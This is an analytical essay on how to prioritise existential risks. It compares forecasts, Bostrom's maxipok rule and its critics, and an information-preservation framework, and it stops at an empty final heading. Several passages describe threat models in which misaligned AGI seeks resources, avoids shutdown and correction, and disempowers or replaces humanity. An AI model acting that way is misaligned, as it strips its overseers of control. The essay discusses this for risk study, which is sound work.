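# One Value or Several? How to Prioritise Existential Risks under Deep Uncertainty

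## What has to be decided, and why are the probabilities so uncertain?

Existential risk prioritisation is the problem of dividing limited money, time and attention among threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The usual list includes misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), engineered pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and asteroid impacts. Work on the problem uses moral philosophy to assess what humanity stands to lose, and decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain.

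A foundation with $50 billion must decide what share to spend on each existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, put this question to participants in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and told them to assume that nobody was yet spending anything on such risks. It also asked how they would split an extra $10,000 and assign 100 new researchers. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that AI received the largest share in every case but one. The exception was in the closing survey, where superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk than to AI. They had judged a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), yet they still gave AI the largest share of the extra $10,000. Hadshar suggests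 that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin.

Ranking threats by probability is therefore not enough to set a budget. The funder also needs to know how much the next dollar would reduce each risk, and how much humanity would lose if prevention failed.

### Existential risk and misaligned AGI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) divides such risks into four classes. The first is human extinction. The second is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. Humanity could stagnate through a collapse without recovery, an endless cycle of collapses, or a plateau, for instance under a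 stable world regime that blocks further technical change. The third is flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches maturity in an irreparably bad form. The fourth is subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently.

Humans can survive the last three. A permanent tyranny could meet the definition without killing anyone, and a war that killed billions would not meet it if civilisation later recovered. The philosopher Toby Ord uses a similar notion, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. The exact boundary is still unsettled. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks, among other things, whether the definition should refer to lost potential or to lost expected value. These differ when the world enters a course that will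 very probably end badly but could still end well, because most of the expected value is then lost while the potential remains.

Misaligned AGI is an AI system with general abilities at or above human level that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Such goals can arise because developers specify an objective poorly, or because the system generalises from its training in a way they did not foresee. If the system can also plan, extra resources, continued operation and freedom from interference become useful for almost any objective, and human attempts to correct it become obstacles, even if it has no hatred of people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that this argument is conditional, since not every capable system must seek power. They also separate three end states: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment,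 in which people may go on living, even prosperously, but cannot regain influence over the long-term course of events.

Published estimates of "AI risk" often cover more than this. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, the forum writer MichaelA lists five kinds of AI catastrophe, including systems that obey a malicious operator and systems that destabilise nuclear strategy as a by-product. MichaelA could not tell which of the five Ord's figure for "unaligned artificial intelligence" includes. A funder choosing between technical alignment research and measures against misuse would need to know which kinds of catastrophe the figure covers.

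### Expected value, and what happens when the odds are missing

The standard way to compare uncertain options is by expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Take two projects of equal cost:

- Project A saves 1,000 lives for certain: 1 × 1,000 = 1,000.
- Project B has a 1 in 100 chance of saving 1,000,000 lives and otherwise saves none: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000.

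Project B has ten times the expected value, although it fails 99 times in 100. Spending on an existential risk usually resembles project B, but with a far smaller probability of success and a far larger stake.

A real case is the dispute over a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States. Physicists argued that the chance of an experiment there destroying the Earth was below 2 in 100 million, and called this safe. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that limit by the world's population of about six billion and got up to 120 expected deaths, without counting future generations. He also cautioned that an upper bound is not an estimate, because the risk could be anywhere below it, and this applies well beyond colliders.

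The calculation needs probabilities, which people can lack in different ways. If an urn holds 10 red balls and 90 black ones, the odds of drawing red are known. If it holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture, the possible outcomes are known but the odds are not, which decision theorists call ambiguity. A person may also be unaware of some of the possibilities, as when the urn contains something nobody thought to list. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, observes that psychologists long studied reasoning using tasks with known odds, such as drawing from urns and decks of cards. But governments and companies work with incomplete data and unreliable sources, and some of their uncertainties may never resolve.

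Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the model of the world or the value of the outcomes. All three are disputed for existential risk. Researchers disagree, for example, about how likely misaligned AGI is, how it would cause a catastrophe, and how bad the various end states would be. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing under deep uncertainty, and these sometimes lead to different choices.

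### Which threats have a record

Natural risks come closest to the first urn. Humans have lived with asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts for hundreds of thousands of years, and Bostrom infers that none of these is likely to wipe them out in the next hundred. If nature had a constant chance *p* of causing extinction in any century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would be (1 − *p*)^2000. That is about two in a billion if *p* is 1%, and about 82% if *p* is 0.01%. A natural risk of 1% per century is therefore very hard to reconcile with human history, though the inference needs some care because nobody would be alive to observe the opposite result. For asteroids, scientists also have data on past impacts.

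According to MichaelA, Ord accepts that humanity's past survival is a weaker guide to the risk from natural pandemics, because air travel and modern medicine have changed how diseases arise and spread. Past survival is also better evidence about the risk of extinction than about the risk of collapse or dystopia.

Climate change has no precedent in the history of civilisation, but tested physical models can narrow the uncertainty about it. In a 2024 talk, Ord judged that the existential risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote his book. At that time, scientists thought that a doubling of carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, with about a 1 in 6 chance of more. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has since narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C, and the world has moved away from the worst emissions path. Both changes make extreme warming less likely,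 and much of the existential risk lay in those extremes.

Ord judges that nuclear risk has risen. Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought nuclear powers closer to war, the last arms control treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in two years, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace, had stopped funding it. No all-out nuclear war has ever taken place, so there is no past frequency from which to estimate its probability. Ord also knew of no scientifically established way in which the arsenals of the time would cause extinction.

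There is no observed frequency or tested model for engineered pandemics or misaligned AGI, so a probability here can only be a credence, which Bostrom describes as roughly the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would hold on present evidence. One way to reach such a number is to break the scenario into steps. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, whose estimate Hadshar sets beside the tournament's, gave 65% to the claim that advanced, agent-like AI will become feasible by 2070, 80% to strong incentives for building it, 40% to the claim that safe versions will be much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones, and 65% to the claim that some deployed systems will then seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage. Each figure is conditional on the steps before it, and the product is about 14%. Few people could defend any of these judgements to within ten percentage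 points, yet changing every step by that much moves the answer to about 6% at the low end or 25% at the high end.

Even a careful analysis that finds a very low probability leaves the risk uncertain, because the analysis may contain a mistake. Suppose scientists calculate the chance of some disaster as 1 in a billion, but their reasoning has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance if the reasoning is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1 in a million to the probability of disaster, a thousand times the calculated risk. Bostrom argues that this kind of error often dominates when the calculated probability is tiny and the science is new.

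Some probability estimates have no analysis behind them. Kent recounts that the physicist Arthur Compton would reportedly accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere or the oceans, and claimed that calculation had put the risk slightly lower. The technical study contained no probability, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, suggested that Compton had made the figure up.

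### The published estimates

Ord gave the most comprehensive set of estimates then available in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the total chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6, the headline figure in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He gave nuclear war and climate change about 1 in 1,000 each, as AlterNet reported in *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years* (2020). He gave unforeseen risks from human activity 1 in 30, the same as engineered pandemics. Ord warned that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA thought that margin surprisingly narrow for this subject, and would allow for errors of several orders of magnitude on some of the risks.

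The 2022 tournament gathered 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on the risks in question. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups differed most over AI, where AI specialists put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

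| Threat | Ord (2020): existential catastrophe in the next 100 years | Superforecasters (2022): extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | – |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes | 0.01% | 0.0043% |
| Unforeseen human causes | 3.3% | – |
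| All causes | 16.7% | 1% |

Ord's category is wider than the tournament's, which counted only a fall in population below 5,000, and his period is longer. These differences partly explain why his estimates are higher, but not why he ranks the risks differently. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely to cause extinction as an engineered pathogen, while Ord thought engineered pandemics were some thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war. His wider definition includes collapse without extinction, which if anything should have raised his figure for nuclear war. Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risk, but the numbers fit this only loosely, since AI risk is five times nuclear risk in the superforecasters' estimates and a hundred times in Ord's.

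Discussion did not bring the groups closer together either, and few participants changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuasive arguments. The makeup of the groups also matters. According to a reader's comment under the institute's announcement, which quotes the full report, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated existential risk as a priority.

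The wording of a question can change the answers more than any of these disagreements do. Another comment points to the tournament's survey of the public, in which people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team and that he expected a smaller one among experts and superforecasters, though nobody in the exchange could say how much smaller. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticises the framing of a survey by the group AI Impacts, in which half of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 5% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

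The forecasters' track records so far do little to show whose long-run estimates to believe. By the time of the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall, and accuracy on these short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to the gold-medal performance that AI systems reached at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. These misses are still relevant to long-run risk, because the superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey raised their estimate of AI extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Anyone who now thinks an early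 arrival more likely than the superforecasters did in 2022 has a reason to go above their original figure.

The newest estimates are conditional on how fast AI advances. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. If AI advances slowly to 2030, the median expert sees a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The chance rises to 10% if AI advances rapidly, to the point where it matches or surpasses the best humans on cognitive and physical tasks. In that rapid case, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause at 15%. The typical expert attributes about two thirds of all such risk to AI in the rapid case and about 30% in the slow one. Humanity might recover from a catastrophe of this size, so these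 forecasts cannot simply replace the extinction figures of 2022.

At the low end, *Critical review of The Precipice* disputes Ord's numbers for both AI and engineered pandemics, and Hadshar's comparison includes an estimate of 0.0005% for AI by 2120, a twenty-thousandth of Ord's. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to give a probability. An average of such figures would depend mostly on whose estimates were included, however precise it looked.

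### How many values, and how many risks

Even with better probabilities, a funder would still have to decide what to protect. People often confuse this choice about values with the choice of how to allocate money. A single-principle framework derives all priorities from one foundational value or rule. Bostrom's maxipok, for example, is the rule that people should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. A pluralist framework takes several values as basic, none reducible to another. When allocating money, a funder can give everything to the risk ranked first or take a portfolio approach and divide it among several risks.

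| | Effort concentrated | Effort spread |
|---|---|---|
| **One basic value** | A funder who cares only about avoiding existential catastrophe gives the whole budget to AI, where she thinks each dollar lowers the total risk most. | The same funder finds that the best AI projects soon run out of room for money, and moves the rest to pandemics and nuclear war. |
| **Several basic values** | A funder who cares separately about present lives, future generations and political freedom concludes that one threat endangers all of them most, and puts everything there. | The same funder concludes that different threats endanger different values, and gives something to each. |

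An argument for several values therefore doesn't by itself justify a portfolio. The participants in the 2022 tournament divided an imaginary $50 billion among several risks, but someone with only one value could have done the same for purely practical reasons. Conversely, a pluralist with a small budget may find that a single project needs all of it to work, and that half the money would protect none of the things she cares about.

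## Can avoiding existential catastrophe serve as the single rule?

Bostrom proposes maxipok as a rule for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, which gives no extra weight to their own family, country or generation. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. A funder who follows it only has to estimate how much each project would raise that probability, and does not have to compare one good future with another.

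Bostrom himself described maxipok as at best a rule of thumb. It could be more than that only if nothing besides avoiding catastrophe can change the long-run future by a comparable amount.

### Why the size of the future favours safety

The argument for maxipok begins with how many people could one day live. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, supposes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars, and that about 10^10 people could live around an average star. The supercluster could then hold about 10^23 people, so each second of delay in settling it means losing more than 10^13 potential lives. If computers could simulate people with experiences like ours, the loss would be about 10^29 lives per second.

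Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. A delay loses much less value than a failure, because galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could change the date of settlement only by years or decades. If the usable period lasts a billion years, one extra percentage point in the chance of reaching it would make up for a delay of ten million years. Bostrom writes that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for a utilitarian who wants to maximise total wellbeing.

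Non-utilitarians can also accept the argument if they think that a large part of what is valuable keeps adding up as the number of lives grows, and that a good life does not count for much less because it comes later. The argument is weaker for people who hold a person-affecting view, which says that we have obligations mainly to those who exist now or will come to exist. For them, extinction is bad because it would cut short the lives of existing people, by an average of perhaps 40 years each. Bostrom puts this in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, so existential risk would be very important but would not override every other concern. He adds that some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from the settlement of space, and that even a 1% chance of this could be worth an enormous amount to them. But they would benefit only if the technology arrived before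 they died, so they would have to trade safety against speed.

Even for someone who values future lives fully, Bostrom's argument does not single out reducing existential risk. *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (Beckstead, 2013) accepts that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important, but points out that many kinds of action might affect it. If the future may contain 10^23 people, making their lives 5% better would also be an enormous gain.

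### Existential impact and trajectory impact

William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), turn this objection into a full critique. They divide the effect of an action into two parts:

ΔEV_x = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

- *x* is the action, and *b* is the baseline, in which the person wastes the time or money instead.
- ΔEV_x is the action's overall impact, the amount by which it raises expected value above the baseline.
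- P_x is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if the person takes the action, and P_b is the same probability under the baseline.
- K_x is the expected value of the future if the person takes the action and no existential catastrophe occurs, and K_b is the corresponding value under the baseline.

The formula measures value relative to existential catastrophe, so catastrophe counts as zero. The expected value of the future is P_xK_x with the action and P_bK_b without it, and the right-hand side is the difference. MacAskill and Assadi call (P_x − P_b)K_b the existential impact, because it comes from a change in the chance of catastrophe. They call P_x(K_x − K_b) the trajectory impact, because it comes from a change in how good the future would be without one.

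An action can score well on one part and badly on the other. In the main example, small terrorist groups have gained bioweapons that could kill everyone on Earth, and the world's governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. If they do, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to 0%. But the new government also reduces cultural and moral diversity and makes authoritarian control permanent, which lowers the value of civilisation at all later times by 5%.

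Set the baseline value of the future, K_b, at 1, and ignore all other existential risks. Then P_b is 0.99, P_x is 1 and K_x is 0.95:

- Existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01
- Trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05
- Overall impact: 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

A person who followed maxipok would form the world government because this raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe, but doing so would make the future worse in expectation.

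The result depends on the numbers. In this example, removing a risk is worthwhile only if the risk is larger than the fraction of later value lost by removing it. If the risk of extinction were 10% instead of 1%, the world government would be worth forming, with an overall impact of 0.10 − 0.05 = +0.05. The result also depends on the loss being too small to count as drastic. If authoritarian control destroyed most of the future's value, the world government would itself be an existential catastrophe, and maxipok would count against it. Real governments would know neither the risk nor the loss, and they could easily disagree about whether authoritarian control would destroy 0.5% or 50% of the future's value.

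MacAskill and Assadi test the rule more generally by stating it precisely as the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best on overall impact must also be close to near-best on existential impact. "Near-best" might mean 90% of the highest possible impact, and "close to near-best" 88%. If this were true, a funder could ignore trajectory impact and lose very little. The rule fails in the bioweapons case, where keeping the status quo is the better choice overall but has no existential impact. Anyone defending the rule as a general guide would have to show that such cases are rare among the decisions that matter most.

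### Do likely futures fall into two groups?

Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if their value varies continuously. MacAskill and Assadi call the strong version of the idea that futures divide this way Dichotomy. It holds if possible futures cluster around two levels of value, one close to zero and one very high, with little probability in between, and if nothing people do can move the future outside these clusters.

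Maxipok follows from Dichotomy with two further assumptions: people can meaningfully change the chance of ending up in the low cluster, and differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between them. How small they must be depends on how much people can change that chance. Suppose that all good futures have values between 0.99 and 1. If someone could lower the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points, improving a good future would matter little by comparison, because it could add at most 0.01. But if she could lower the chance by only a tenth of a point, achieving that 0.01 improvement would be worth ten times as much as reducing the risk.

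MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments for Dichotomy. One is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually approach the best possible one. They compare this to the way an object that comes close enough to a planet is pulled by gravity into orbit or onto the surface, and does not hang halfway. On this view, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of possible value would go on to achieve 90%.

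They reply that a single immortal dictator could end up with all the power. The dictator might learn what is morally right and not care, or might avoid any argument that could change his mind. He would have no competitors to push him towards a better society. Even without a dictator, people could adopt a mistaken ideology, or earlier decisions could prevent them from acting on their moral beliefs.

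A more optimistic argument is that people will devote more to moral aims as they grow richer, because their own needs are soon met but they can always find more good to do. Suppose a person's satisfaction is 10 ln(x) + 0.001y, where *x* is what she spends on herself and *y* is what she spends on moral aims. Once she has spent 10,000 on herself, another unit brings her more satisfaction if it goes to moral aims. With a million to spend, she would give 99% of it to them, even though she cares only slightly about morality. MacAskill and Assadi object that some selfish wants have no natural limit either, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to own as many stars as possible. The moral aims could also be wrong. People might, for example, spend the resources of the cosmos on temples to their favoured god.

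One reader of their work suggested that people who want to do whatever is right, rather than promote a fixed cause, would come to agree as they pooled their evidence. The theorems behind this suggestion assume that people share the same prior beliefs, which people with different moralities may not. Even if people did agree, their shared moral view could be mistaken.

Another argument for Dichotomy is that value has an upper limit, and a wide range of decent futures would come close to it. One can model this by adding up everyone's wellbeing and applying a function that levels off, such as the hyperbolic tangent. In suitable units, a total of 3 has a value of 0.995 and a total of 30 has a value of almost exactly 1, so a future with ten times as much wellbeing is only half a percent better. The argument has some intuitive support, since few people would give up a guaranteed future of a hundred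 billion happy, free people for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of extinction.

MacAskill and Assadi raise several difficulties:

- The limit has to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it, but high enough that the present world is not already close to it. Nothing obvious would put it in that range.
- If value levels off as wellbeing accumulates, then what is best to do today depends on how well ancient societies or alien civilisations fared, which seems absurd.
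- If the universe contains a great deal of wellbeing elsewhere, humans can change the total only slightly. A curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so someone who accepts the limit would make much the same choices as someone who does not, though she would care more about losses than gains.
- Suffering seems to have no corresponding limit. A world of people in agony seems about ten times worse if it is ten times larger. Bad futures would then spread out over a long range below zero, with no second cluster.

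They also draw a more extreme conclusion from the lack of a limit on suffering. If a single happy solar system comes close to the upper limit on value, and civilisation could fill about 10^22 star systems with suffering, then even a tiny chance of that outcome would make human survival bad in expectation. Many people distrust inferences like this one, which multiply a vast harm by a tiny probability. The four difficulties above do not depend on it.

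The remaining argument is that the best uses of resources are vastly better than almost all others. If happiness is what matters, the best use might be whatever kind of computer produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilisation would then either devote itself to this use or achieve almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi's test for this argument is demanding. The best uses must produce, on average, over a thousand times as much value per unit of resources as the other positive uses that future people are likely to choose. They warn against counting every possible use, because people don't choose at random, just as a car company will probably make a working car even though almost every way of arranging matter fails to make one.

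The evidence on human experience is mixed. In one survey, over half of the respondents called their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that some experiences can be far more intense than others. But research on perception suggests the opposite, because felt intensity tends to rise only with the logarithm of a stimulus such as light or sound. Both could be true if intensity levels off within one kind of experience but differs hugely between kinds. People also seem unwilling to exchange ten years as good as the best moments of their lives for a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience. This suggests that they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have known, though they may be unable to imagine it. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided on whether the best uses are so much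 better than the rest. Even if the best uses are that much better, they think Dichotomy could fail because different groups may control different shares of the future.

### Divided resources, uncertainty and lock-in

Suppose some future groups put their resources to the best use, while others produce nothing of value. If the first group controls 60% of all resources, the future has 60% of its possible value, and if it controls 20%, the future has 20%. Such intermediate outcomes are possible no matter how good the best use is.

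The formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.9 and the expected value of the future without catastrophe is 0.6. Raising the chance by 0.01 adds 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 to the overall expected value. Raising the value of the future without catastrophe by 0.01 adds 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, which is 50% more. Which project a funder should prefer still depends on how much each increase costs, and nobody has good estimates of those costs.

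The reader who expected pooled evidence to bring moral agreement also objected that if vast numbers of groups shared the universe, their differences would average out and the total would be hard to influence. Averaging removes chance differences between groups, but not the effect of a change that shifts all of them in the same way, such as a rule for dividing up space that favours violent conquerors. The objection is stronger against promoting one particular group than against improving the rules.

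MacAskill and Assadi also argue from uncertainty. Someone unsure whether futures cluster at two levels or spread across the whole range should average the two possibilities, and the average has a good deal of probability in the middle. MacAskill and Assadi admit that this is too quick, since the futures at stake might be so much better if Dichotomy is true that this possibility dominates the average. Whether that is so depends on how one compares value across moral theories, and most of the methods they consider give no such result. Some methods do favour the view that the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than the rest. But those methods favour a view on which the best uses are a hundred thousand times better even more strongly, and one on which they are ten billion times better more strongly still, and so on without end. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a sign that something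 is wrong with the methods.

All of this would matter little if every effect short of catastrophe faded with time. The effects of dictatorships, wars and changes of belief might all disappear over thousands of years. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would support a narrower rule than maxipok, which is to maximise the chance that some civilisation originating from humans survives. Preventing a takeover by misaligned AGI would then lose its priority, because AI systems that killed everyone could carry on such a civilisation.

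They also doubt that such effects would fade. They think lock-in, in which civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, is at least as likely this century as extinction. AGI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because digital systems can copy themselves exactly, store backups and check that their goals have not changed. If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, the first division of territory in space might also be permanent. Short-lived events could decide what becomes permanent. A dictator who is secure for only ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and if AGI arrives in those years, he might never lose power.

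MacAskill and Assadi's estimate of the probability of lock-in is a judgement with no past record to support it. The reader who raised the point about averaging also doubted that AGI would preserve its values so reliably, because new evidence and experience could change its aims or even the meaning of the concepts it uses to define them. That would weaken the argument from enforced constitutions, but not the one from the division of space. To refute the precise form of maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi need lock-in only to be likely enough, and open enough to influence, that improving what gets locked in can compete with preventing catastrophe.

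They would replace maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", events around which human decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Their proposals include international agreements to slow the development of AGI, clauses that make major treaties lapse unless governments renew them, and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. Some of these could also reduce existential risk, so in practice the two approaches overlap.

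### How strong are the replies?

*Against Maxipok* (2026), a summary by MacAskill and Assadi, drew several replies on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. The most detailed are by Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has written with MacAskill and Ord on comparing moral theories, and appear in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*. He argues that a heuristic cannot be true or false. Since any heuristic will sometimes give the wrong answer, he thinks it should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics people might use. He says that "strong maxipok", the claim that almost everyone who wants to do the most good impartially should adopt the rule, can be false, and he has argued against it himself. He also objects that MacAskill and Assadi show at most that better actions exist, without giving practical guidance for finding them or showing that people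 who looked for them would do better than people who followed maxipok.

This is a fair defence of maxipok as a rule of thumb. The bioweapons case is a single error, which is not enough to discredit a heuristic. The alternative may also be harder to use, because deciding whether an event could change the value of the future by 0.1% requires more guesswork than deciding whether it could kill everyone. Nobody in the exchange offered a record of how well either rule works. But defending maxipok this way means giving up the idea that it could be the foundation of all priorities. Someone who uses a rule of thumb needs another standard to recognise when it fails, and in the bioweapons case that standard is expected value.

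Cotton-Barratt also thinks that supporters of maxipok need only a weaker form of Dichotomy. His version concerns things that could become locked in, have predictable long-term effects and lead away from the best futures. Under it, most of these would leave civilisation with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had, and so would themselves count as existential catastrophes. He accepts exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that uses it well and one that does not.

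If Cotton-Barratt is right, maxipok covers most of what MacAskill and Assadi want people to work on. Someone who followed it would have to consider the rights of digital beings and the division of space, as well as pandemics and nuclear war. His reply therefore supports the rule more than it supports a narrow focus on extinction. However, he offers the 10% figure as an intuition, and it would be hard to test. A permanent regime that lowered the value of the future by 5% would still be an exception, and a funder would have to estimate the loss to recognise such a case.

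Another forum reader argued that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should become permanent. The reader added that people who try to settle such questions may be tempted to act alone and force the outcome they prefer.

This is a good reason for governments to start with extinction, which almost everyone wants to avoid. It gives less support to maxipok as a whole, because existential catastrophe also includes permanent tyranny, and rival states do not agree on what counts as tyranny. Several of the measures MacAskill and Assadi favour would also leave the choice of future open. Rivals could accept a temporary ban on claims in space even if they disagreed about who should eventually own it. A private foundation depends less on agreement between states, though it too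 may find partners more easily for preventing a pandemic than for redesigning world government.

### Which risk comes first?

If a funder accepts maxipok despite these objections, the rule still gives her no way to choose between catastrophes. Extinction, unrecoverable collapse and permanent tyranny all count equally as failures to reach an OK outcome, even if she thinks one is far worse than the others.

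A funder who accepts maxipok also cannot rank the threats without further information. Ord and the superforecasters of 2022 disagree on whether engineered pandemics or nuclear war is the greater danger, and she could side with either. She also needs to know what her money would achieve. Suppose one project would reduce a 10% risk to 9.9%, and another, at the same cost, would halve a 0.1% risk. The first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and the second by 0.05, so maxipok favours the first. If the estimate for the first project is three times too high, its true effect is about 0.03 points, and the funder should have chosen the second. Ord warned that his own estimates of the risks could be wrong by that much, and estimates of what a project would achieve usually rest on even less evidence.

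## Why might preserving information be the foundational value, and does the argument work?

A funder who distrusts her probability estimates might turn to a principle that doesn't need them, such as preserving information. Nobody knows what a species, a language or a piece of research will be worth in a thousand years, and once it is lost, nobody can recover it. If that were reason enough to preserve it, the funder could justify preventing human extinction without estimating probabilities or first deciding what makes a future good.

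### The Informational Preservation Framework

*Foundations, Operationalization, and Implications for Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Nero, 2026) builds a general theory of decision-making, the Informational Preservation Framework, on this idea. Nero contributes to the Effective Altruism Forum, and the theory exists only as forum posts and an unrefereed preprint. It has attracted almost no published response. Neither the original post nor a post with a revised abstract drew any comments, and the latter had a score of −3.

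The theory rests on a single axiom, and Nero accepts that nobody can prove it. In the original post, the axiom is that preserving information is "the dominant strategy under uncertainty", because nobody can calculate every possible future and destroying information is irreversible. Nero's revised abstract makes the slightly weaker claim that preserving possibilities "weakly dominates" eliminating them when their future value is radically uncertain.

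"Information" here means a system's capacity to generate distinct future trajectories, or courses it could take over time. Extinction destroys information in this sense, even if museums keep the bones, because the species can no longer evolve in any of the many directions it could have taken.

Nero gives four reasons to accept the axiom:

- Uncertainty about the future is irreducible. Quantum events are indeterminate, small differences in chaotic systems grow into large ones, complex systems have properties that their parts do not reveal, and nobody can foresee what people will do with existing knowledge.
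- Destroying information increases entropy, and the second law of thermodynamics makes this irreversible. Recovering the information would take a prohibitive amount of energy, if it were possible at all.
- Knowledge that once seemed useless has often become important. Number theory led to modern cryptography, research on fruit flies to human molecular medicine, and general relativity to satellite navigation.
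- Someone who preserves information can still use it or discard it later, whereas someone who destroys it gives up that choice for good.

The historical examples are a biased sample, because they include only successes. To estimate how often neglected knowledge becomes useful, we would also have to count the knowledge that never did. Unforeseen uses can also be harmful. Research on the atomic nucleus had no obvious application in the 1920s, but it later led to nuclear weapons. Irreducible uncertainty is therefore a reason to expect unknown harms as well as unknown benefits.

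Nero describes the axiom as a claim about the limits of knowledge, not a moral claim in the traditional sense. But Nero also writes that the framework maximises "the space of possibilities", whereas classical utilitarianism maximises wellbeing. Limits on knowledge cannot establish what people should maximise, so the framework needs a value judgement that the axiom does not justify.

The original post presents information as a better criterion than wellbeing, dignity or flourishing, because people who disagree radically about morality could still measure it and coordinate around it. In the revised abstract, Nero treats values such as wellbeing and dignity as special cases of preserving information rather than as competitors to it. On this view, each value is a way of pursuing a particular type of trajectory, and is also an intellectual product whose loss would reduce the total space of possibilities.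 Nero then derives rules for what to preserve, control or eliminate, and concludes that people should delegate much of the work to AGI.

The argument that wellbeing is a special case of information confuses the idea of wellbeing with wellbeing itself. A society could keep every book ever written about happiness while its members lived in misery. Someone who cares about wellbeing also wants to rule out some futures, such as those that contain mass torture, but ruling them out is a loss if the aim is to keep as many trajectories possible as we can. This conflict would not arise if wellbeing were a special case of information.

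### Floridi's information ethics

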